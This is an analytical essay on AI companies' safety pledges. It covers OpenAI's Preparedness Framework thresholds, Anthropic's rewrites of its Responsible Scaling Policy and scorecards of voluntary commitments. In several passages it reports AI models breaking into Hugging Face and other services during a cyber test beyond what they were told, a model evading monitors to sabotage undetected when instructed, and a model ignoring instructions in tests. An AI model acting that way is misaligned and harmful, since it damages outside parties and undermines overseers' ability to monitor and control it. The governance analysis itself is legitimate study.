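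Under the conditions from *Kisor*, OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its interpretation officially before anyone accused it of a breach. But it did so together with the model whose launch depended on that interpretation.

### Whether the model was autonomous

Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed grounds for thinking that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks performed by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability on these tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

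The other evidence in the OpenAI system card is mixed:

- GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 percent of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours.
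- Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI assumed that the model had High cybersecurity ability because it couldn't rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no good test for it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own interpretation.

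OpenAI probably did not have safeguards that met the required standard. It was monitoring internal use of the model, and thought the results suggested a low tendency toward misalignment. But the monitoring took place after the model had acted, and OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

The disagreement mattered legally because SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office's later actions were a response to the Hugging Face break-in that July. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As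 Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). No public ruling has settled how to read the framework's table.

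### Whether the Hugging Face models were Critical

In July 2026, two OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Critics told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*) that the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

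A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two tests. The first is that, without human intervention, it can find flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and build working "zero-day" exploits for them. It must be able to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems", with exploits "of all severity levels". The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

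Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical. But he acknowledged that "all severity levels" was ambiguous. It could mean that a model has to show it can exploit the most serious kinds of flaw, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core, or that the severity of the flaws doesn't matter. The stricter reading seems better, because OpenAI could have left the phrase out if it meant the looser one.

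It is also unclear whether the models met the first test. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they had hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Five services may not be "many", and a site that hosts AI models is not obviously "critical" in the way that a power grid is. But the models could still have met the test, because they may have abilities that they did not use in this incident.

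These doubts don't matter if the models met the second test, which does not mention severity, critical systems or a minimum number of targets. According to KQED, the models were told to hack, but not to break into another company. They seem to have chosen the target and worked out the attack themselves. Johnston said they had operated independently over a weekend and used several zero-day exploits in sequence. The framework gives the use of new zero-day exploits as an example of a novel operation.

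The remaining doubt is mostly about the word "hardened", which has no sharp boundary. Hugging Face evidently had some working defenses, since it detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test. OpenAI's own test environment is a weaker example of a hardened target. In an August letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote that the environment was not secure and isolated, and that OpenAI had failed to confirm that it was.

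The thresholds are also open-textured, because they describe what "a model" can do. According to Forlini, OpenAI staff said in August that the AI agents had worked together for months before the hack. The thresholds do not specify whether a group's achievement counts toward the rating of each model involved or only the strongest. There is a good case that the stronger model met the second test, but the wording leaves OpenAI room to disagree.

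OpenAI has said little about how it resolved these questions. When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, it did not answer, but said it was conducting a thorough review. On August 7 it repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On September 1 it described a different model, Astra, as the first it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not given that rating to the unreleased model from the break-in. OpenAI did not compare the break-in with the two tests in either post. It wrote that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the incident, but this does not answer the critics, because the framework measures a model's abilities with its refusals largely removed.

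The incident also revived the February dispute. If these models worked independently for days, they seem to have had long-range autonomy. Even OpenAI's reading would then require misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and Johnston asked where they were. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI could reply that running a test is not "large-scale internal deployment". If that is correct, the safeguard did not apply to the activity in which the models escaped.

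### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI says Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The company's posts give this sequence of events for 2026. "Reinforcement learning" is training in which a model improves by receiving rewards for good results.

| Date | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
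| August 7 | Announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, and began pausing Astra activities that did not meet new security requirements |
| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold, while others continued |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
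| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's evidence for the Critical rating included assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks. One attack gave it full control of the operating system, the sort of severe exploit that Johnston had thought the first test might require. In summarizing its finding, OpenAI wrote that Astra could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", but did not mention severity or explain how many systems count as "many".

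Under the framework, if a model is Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. It is unclear when this duty began for Astra. If it began only when OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, the company may never have needed to halt, since by then it considered its safeguards sufficient. If "cannot rule out" was enough, as it had been for the High rating in February, the duty began on August 7. The earlier date seems better because a company that could wait for certainty before halting would have a reason to test slowly, and because the framework calls for "extreme caution" and additional safeguards even when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical.

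The two-week pause is weak evidence of compliance on either view. OpenAI described it as a response to the Hugging Face incident, so at least part of it probably came before the Astra finding. OpenAI's actions after August 7 are more relevant, and the pause was only partial then. Some Astra training and evaluations continued because they already met the new security requirements.

In ordinary English, a partial pause is not a halt. OpenAI described pausing, slowing and delaying in its posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1, but did not use the word "halt". Its position is somewhat stronger if the commitment is read more narrowly, as requiring it to stop only the training that makes a model more capable. It held back its largest runs, and it wrote that the smaller ones were for studying the model's behavior and checking safeguards. But the posts don't separate training that made Astra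 safer from training that made it more capable, and the same run can do both.

A sensible objection to the broad reading is that a complete halt could prevent the work that would allow development to resume. Researchers need to run a model to test its safeguards, and perhaps to train it further to make it safer. OpenAI wrote that it was moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first.

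OpenAI's best defense is that the duty to halt had already ended. The clause requires the company only to specify safeguards, not to implement them. By August 7 OpenAI had security requirements definite enough to sort Astra activities into those that could continue and those that had to stop. On this view, the duty to halt ended once those requirements existed, and OpenAI then followed a second duty, to have adequate safeguards during development, by pausing any work that did not yet have them. This reading makes good sense of the framework and fits OpenAI's actions fairly well.

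Whether OpenAI complied, however, depends on whether it had finished specifying the Critical standard by August 7. On August 18 the company wrote that over the previous weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. On September 1 it wrote that it had held back certain larger runs while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment. If those bars were part of the Critical standard, OpenAI was still working on the standard after August 7, and the smaller training runs should have stopped too. If they were extra precautions for unusually large runs, OpenAI may have complied. It is unclear from the company's posts whether the bars were part of the standard or extra precautions.

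A dated, published standard for the Critical level would have settled most of this dispute, but the framework doesn't contain one. Its descriptions of safeguards and security controls are for the High level, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025. OpenAI's posts on Astra describe many specific measures, such as isolated environments, encryption of saved versions of the model, and monitoring of its reasoning and actions. They don't state how well these measures have to work for a Critical model. The halting clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish its standard, but unless it does, outsiders cannot check whether the company met that standard.

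The pause was still a real sacrifice for OpenAI. Forlini reported that it was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also published results that favored its decision to release Astra. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56 percent of the time.

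However, OpenAI's safety overview for the release also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI pointed out that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. That may well justify the release, but the case for safety now depends more on the model behaving well and less on the company's ability to catch bad behavior.

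### The promised rewrite

OpenAI had expected to settle some of these questions in advance. In the April 2025 framework, it wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. This was more a prediction than a promise, and it was wrong. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework, but released Astra sixteen days later under the 2025 version.

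The revision had not appeared by early December. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current safeguards, from research through to public release.

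OpenAI has also not yet published the clarification it promised in February. The table it called ambiguous still has its original wording, ten months after the company explained what it had meant.

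## Can a company rewrite a pledge when it begins to bind?

OpenAI had expected to revise its framework before it released Astra, but did not. Anthropic, by contrast, has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. In February 2026 it removed the policy's best-known promise, to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models.

### From a pause to public goals

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was stricter and applied to models that could, for example, help people create dangerous weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes the 2023 policy's central promise to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

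The table lists the main changes since then. A change is substantive if it alters what Anthropic has to do or when, and a clarification if it only explains what the company already meant.

| Version | Main changes | Substance or clarification |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Made a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own a reason for more testing, where it had triggered stricter safeguards; added a threshold for advancing AI research; widened an exception for competition | Substance, partly looser and partly stricter |
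| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance; added a threshold for helping state weapons programs | Substance, partly looser and partly stricter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Narrowed the ASL-3 security standard | Substance, looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the unilateral pause with public goals, Risk Reports and promises that depend on competitors | Substance, looser on pausing and stricter on reporting |
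| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research; noted that Anthropic may pause even where it has not promised to | Mostly clarification, but the new threshold has some substance |
| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Substance, stricter |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Substance, mixed |
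| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Redefined the research threshold again; gave fewer staff the unredacted Risk Reports; required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public ones | Both, with the substance mixed |

The two revisions of spring 2025 are the clearest cases of Anthropic changing a promise just as it began to bind. Anthropic had promised to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it had to know how to recognize an ASL-4 model before it built an ASL-3 one. On March 31 it dropped this promise, because dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

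On May 14 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of model weights. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

Anthropic said in its changelog that the main danger at ASL-3 was large numbers of people using a model without its restrictions. It said outsiders were more likely to do that with a jailbreak, a trick for getting past the restrictions, than by stealing the weights, and that few employees could steal them. This is a plausible reason for a narrower standard, but it doesn't seem to depend on anything Anthropic had just learned. The changelog also doesn't indicate whether the company could have met the broader standard in time for the launch.

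The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The rewrite, Version 3.0, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". In its Risk Reports, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

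Anthropic still promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, found that it had weakened several promises about the future. It turned its promise of security strong enough to stop states from stealing its model weights into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also removed a threshold for models that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of such a model to acceptable levels. The removal of this duty attracted less attention than the change to the pause commitment, though the duty would probably have applied sooner.

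The remaining research threshold also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined it as a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". By July, Anthropic was measuring progress against the fastest sustained rate it had seen in any period without significant help from AI. If larger budgets had made progress faster in 2025 than in earlier years, for example, the threshold would be higher than it was in February. However, a model could now also meet the threshold by being able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff, so the new definition is stricter in some situations and looser in others. The definition matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only if someone has a model above this threshold, or soon will.

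The weapons threshold also became easier to meet in one way and harder in another. In February, a model had to give significant help toward a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Since May, a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's (2026) policy page, updated on December 2, still lists version 3.4 as current.

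### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy has always made some allowance for competitors. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The other developer had to be creating a serious risk to which Anthropic would add little, and Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

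Under that version, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them because of a competitor. Since February 2026 it has started with weaker promises, which become stronger in three situations listed in the policy's Appendix A:

- *Anthropic is in the lead.* As already described, Anthropic must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model.
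- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it can.
- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard significantly improves on its own, and could adopt it for about the same effort or cost as the competitor, or less. It will then make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay anything.

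These promises leave a large gap. If Anthropic and a careless competitor both have highly capable models, then Anthropic is not in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures, so it has no duty to delay. This is true even if every other developer is careful. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this leaves the decision to the company.

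OpenAI's clause on competitors more closely resembles Anthropic's old one. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another company has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own safeguards only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the other company, with information to support that claim. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune when the clause appeared in April 2025 that it foreshadowed a race to the bottom.

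An example shows how differently the two companies' clauses work. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each have a model that can automate AI research. A competitor, Lab X, then announces that a model it uses only internally does the work of its entire research staff. Lab X publishes nothing about its safeguards.

Anthropic would have a duty to delay as the leader only if it had clear evidence that neither Lab X nor anyone else was close. Lab X's announcement would make that evidence very hard to find, even if Lab X was exaggerating. Anthropic would have a duty to match its competitors only if it had strong evidence about Lab X's security, monitoring and tests for misalignment, which Lab X has kept secret. So neither duty to delay would apply. The promise to copy a better safeguard needs less evidence. A technical paper describing one safeguard and its cost might be enough, but Lab X has published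 none.

OpenAI, on the other hand, could lower its safeguards only after confirming that Lab X's model was High or Critical and lacked comparable protections. An announcement about a model OpenAI can't test would hardly be rigorous confirmation. If Lab X released the model, OpenAI could test its abilities and try to get past its restrictions, but it would still know little about Lab X's internal security.

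OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards in place if it doesn't know what a competitor is doing, whereas Anthropic in the same position is relieved of a duty to delay. But if Anthropic relies on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, its Risk Report must set out what it knows about their models and safeguards.

### The arguments over the rewrite

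Anthropic's main argument is about collective action, since the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

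In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory studies were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. It said the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Some of the security that future models might need seemed impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

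The collective action problem is real, but the old policy already allowed for it with an exception for competition. Williams and Freund thought that if Anthropic had kept its promise and relied on this exception when it needed to, it would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk, even when that was false. They preferred that Anthropic change the commitment honestly rather than keep one it would not follow in practice. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive after considering the Roadmap and Risk Reports.

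Williams and Freund still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They argued that breaking a promise to pause would have caused a public outcry, while a report admitting high risk and justifying the release probably won't. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. If no company can solve the problem alone, they argued, Anthropic should do more to promote regulation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and discussed voluntary steps that Anthropic, which Amodei leads, had taken toward them.

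Mowshowitz objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had treated the old one. He argued that a company whose commitment depends on its competitors should say so from the start, but Anthropic had presented its exception as something for emergencies. He also thought Anthropic was now willing to cross dangerous thresholds before anyone else. That is only partly right. Anthropic can go first if a competitor is close behind, but it must still delay if it clearly has a long lead.

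Mowshowitz pointed out that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, one of the strongest critics he quotes, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thought that people who break promises should be held accountable, even when breaking them is right.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, makes the strongest argument against Anthropic, which is that commitments exist so that people can rely on them when circumstances are unfavorable. Anthropic learned some things after 2023 that it could not easily have predicted, such as how ambiguous its biology tests would become, and these are good reasons to revise a policy. Competition is a much weaker reason, because Anthropic wrote the policy for an industry that was already competitive, and a promise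 to pause would rarely be needed in an industry without competitors.

The dispute became much more public on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of relying on a reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organizers cited the dropped commitments to pause. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to the Center's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The signatories include people who want AI development to stop and people who want it to go as fast as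 possible, so their agreement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for any particular pledge.

Amodei had answered a similar criticism in October, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by defending the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a cost to its business, including supporting California's SB 53, filtering biological content aggressively and delaying its Mythos model. These are evidence that the company will sometimes make sacrifices without a pledge that requires them. But a company gives up flexibility when it makes a commitment, so the need for flexibility can't show that the commitment meant nothing.

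### Whether Anthropic was allowed to change the policy

Anthropic seems to have followed its own rules for making changes. The rules require the board to approve a new version and the company to publish it by the day it takes effect and record the differences. Version 2.2 had much the same requirements. Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved the rewrite, and neither he nor Williams and Freund allege that Anthropic skipped a step.

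However, these rules require no advance notice of a change, allow any promise to be deleted and give outsiders no vote. Anthropic could have removed the promise to pause on the morning of a launch that would have broken it. Mowshowitz notes that the 2023 text had suggested a higher bar for changing commitments than the company eventually applied. The policy's own rules allowed what Anthropic did, though contract law has separate tests for a power to change terms at will.

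### How candid Anthropic was

It is mostly unfair to say that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" in the February rewrite. The company announced the change, wrote in the policy that it "cannot commit" to unilaterally following its recommendations for the industry, and explained why. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, published a long defense the same day, *responsible scaling policy v3*, saying he expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments".

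Anthropic could still have been clearer. Its official announcement never used the word "pause", so readers had to work out that the central promise was gone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". In mid-2026, the version list on its website (Anthropic, 2026) linked to marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but not for version 3.0, where readers most needed one. The accusation fits the spring 2025 revisions better, since Anthropic disclosed those in short, technical changelog entries.

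Another question is when Anthropic should have told the public that the promise was in doubt. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that staff had wide access in January 2025 to early discussion of something like version 3.0. Four months later, version 2.2 still contained the public commitment. A company can discuss a change without deciding on it, and companies rarely publish early drafts. But people outside Anthropic continued to rely on a promise that many employees knew might not last.

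### Whether Anthropic wronged anyone

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that if I lead you to expect that I will do something, and you will suffer a significant loss if I don't, I must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. An early warning may be enough. For Scanlon, a promise creates a stronger duty. If you wanted assurance that I would do something, and I gave it for that reason, I must do it unless you release me or I have a special justification for not doing it.

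Anthropic's best defense is that it never gave such an assurance, because the policy always allowed for revision. That is a good answer to someone who relied only on the text, but a much weaker one to people whom Anthropic's staff encouraged to expect more. Habryka recalled that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained in an online discussion that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change.

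Thomas's account is especially helpful because he supports the new policy. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 many employees had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement" and counted himself among those who had acted poorly. He also acknowledged that the earlier policy had played some role in recruiting people worried about safety, though he thought talk of not advancing the frontier of AI had mattered more. Ó hÉigeartaigh suspected that Anthropic had also used the commitments to attract investors, but could not confirm it.

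The February announcement let people who were still deciding whether to trust or work for Anthropic change their plans. It could do little for people who had already joined the company because of the promise, or who had argued for voluntary commitments instead of regulation when governments were more willing to regulate. Whether or not they could sue, they have a reasonable moral complaint, mainly about what Anthropic's staff led them to believe in 2023 and 2024 and how long the company left that impression uncorrected.

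## How well have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Anyone can compare the old and new text of a revised pledge, but it is harder to find out whether a company has done what an unrevised pledge requires. The most thorough attempt to do so covers the eight commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own words, and gave each company a one or a zero on each indicator. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (76 percent).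 The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which signed last, scored 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's existing business practices fit the commitments better.

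| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's large problems | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

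The paper gives two average scores for the security of model weights because it scores Palantir at zero in the text and at 100 percent in a table. With either score, this commitment has the lowest average.

The score for watermarks is somewhat inflated because companies that make no audio or image models, such as Anthropic, automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result for any commitment. Some other points were also easy to earn. For example, all 16 companies described what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell them.

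### What a score of zero shows

The researchers gave a zero when they didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept part of a commitment, so a company that scored zero may still have kept it. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything, so a company could have excellent security for its model weights, keep the details secret and score zero.

Some individual scores show how strict the test was. Adobe wrote that it red-teamed Firefly, its image generator, but got a zero for internal red teaming because it was unclear which risks the testing covered. Anthropic got a zero for limiting access to model weights because its policy described access controls but did not specifically apply them to weights.

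A company might also have scored zero for a model that the commitments didn't cover. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, but Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model. If a company's best model was never more powerful than GPT-4, the company arguably had no duty to red-team it.

The researchers gave a score of one for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. The study also can't show whether a company acted because of its pledge or would have done the same without it.

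The scores are therefore better evidence about transparency than about conduct. Seventeen months after the first companies signed, the public could confirm only about half of what the signatories had promised.

### One commitment, two rubrics

Vague wording was a major reason the two scorers disagreed. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for instance, which might mean stopping a model from generating abusive images or monitoring how young children use chatbots. Wang and colleagues questioned whether commitments this general mean anything. They recommended that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

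Even a fairly concrete commitment can be scored in different ways. The companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their AI systems, *or* to include those systems in their existing bug bounty programs. The researchers scored each option separately, so a company that did only one got 50 percent. Adobe got half marks for adding Firefly to its existing program, but since the commitment allowed companies to choose either option, Adobe seems to have done everything it promised.

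Another reasonable rubric would give full marks to any company that met either indicator. Eight of the 16 companies did, so the average score would rise from 34 to 50 percent. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta would go from half to full marks on the same evidence. This alternative is better for deciding whether a company kept its commitment, although the original rubric better measures how much a company does to encourage outside reports.

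### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 Paris summit is much easier to check. Four more companies had joined the original 16 by then.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the results as of about March 2025:

- *Published a framework:* Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
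- *Published something else:* IBM, which summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- *Published nothing:* 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

xAI's framework was only a draft. The company said it would finish it within three months but took until August 2025. The companies that had missed the deadline altogether made little progress. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight of the 20 signatories as having broken the promise, including all three Chinese companies. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published frameworks when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026.

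Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework, which was the easiest part of the promise to check. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original 16 companies had not delivered every component, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. The companies had also promised to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 published frameworks below 25 percent for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them, so arguably none of the 12 companies fully kept the promise about thresholds.

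### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information. In an August 2025 open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking this promise. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, calling it experimental, but did not publish a model card (a short report on the model and its safety) until mid-April. The parliamentarians wrote that this set a dangerous precedent. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

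The parliamentarians had a good point about the purpose of the promise, because a safety report is much less useful if people are already using the model. Their case on the wording is weaker, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model and does not specify whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. In their letter, they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, which is the natural meaning of the word, although the commitment left this open.

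### How outside groups grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

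| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Published |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Published |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Signed but did not publish |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | D | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Did not sign |
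| Mistral | F | F | Signed but did not publish |

These grades reflect the reviewers' opinion of how safely the companies behave, not how well they keep their promises. Z.ai got a better overall grade than xAI, even though xAI published the framework it had promised and Z.ai did not. The institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek got a failing grade although it had not signed the Seoul commitments.

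The index also gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement the institute organized in 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably decline to do either and still keep every pledge it had made. The institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

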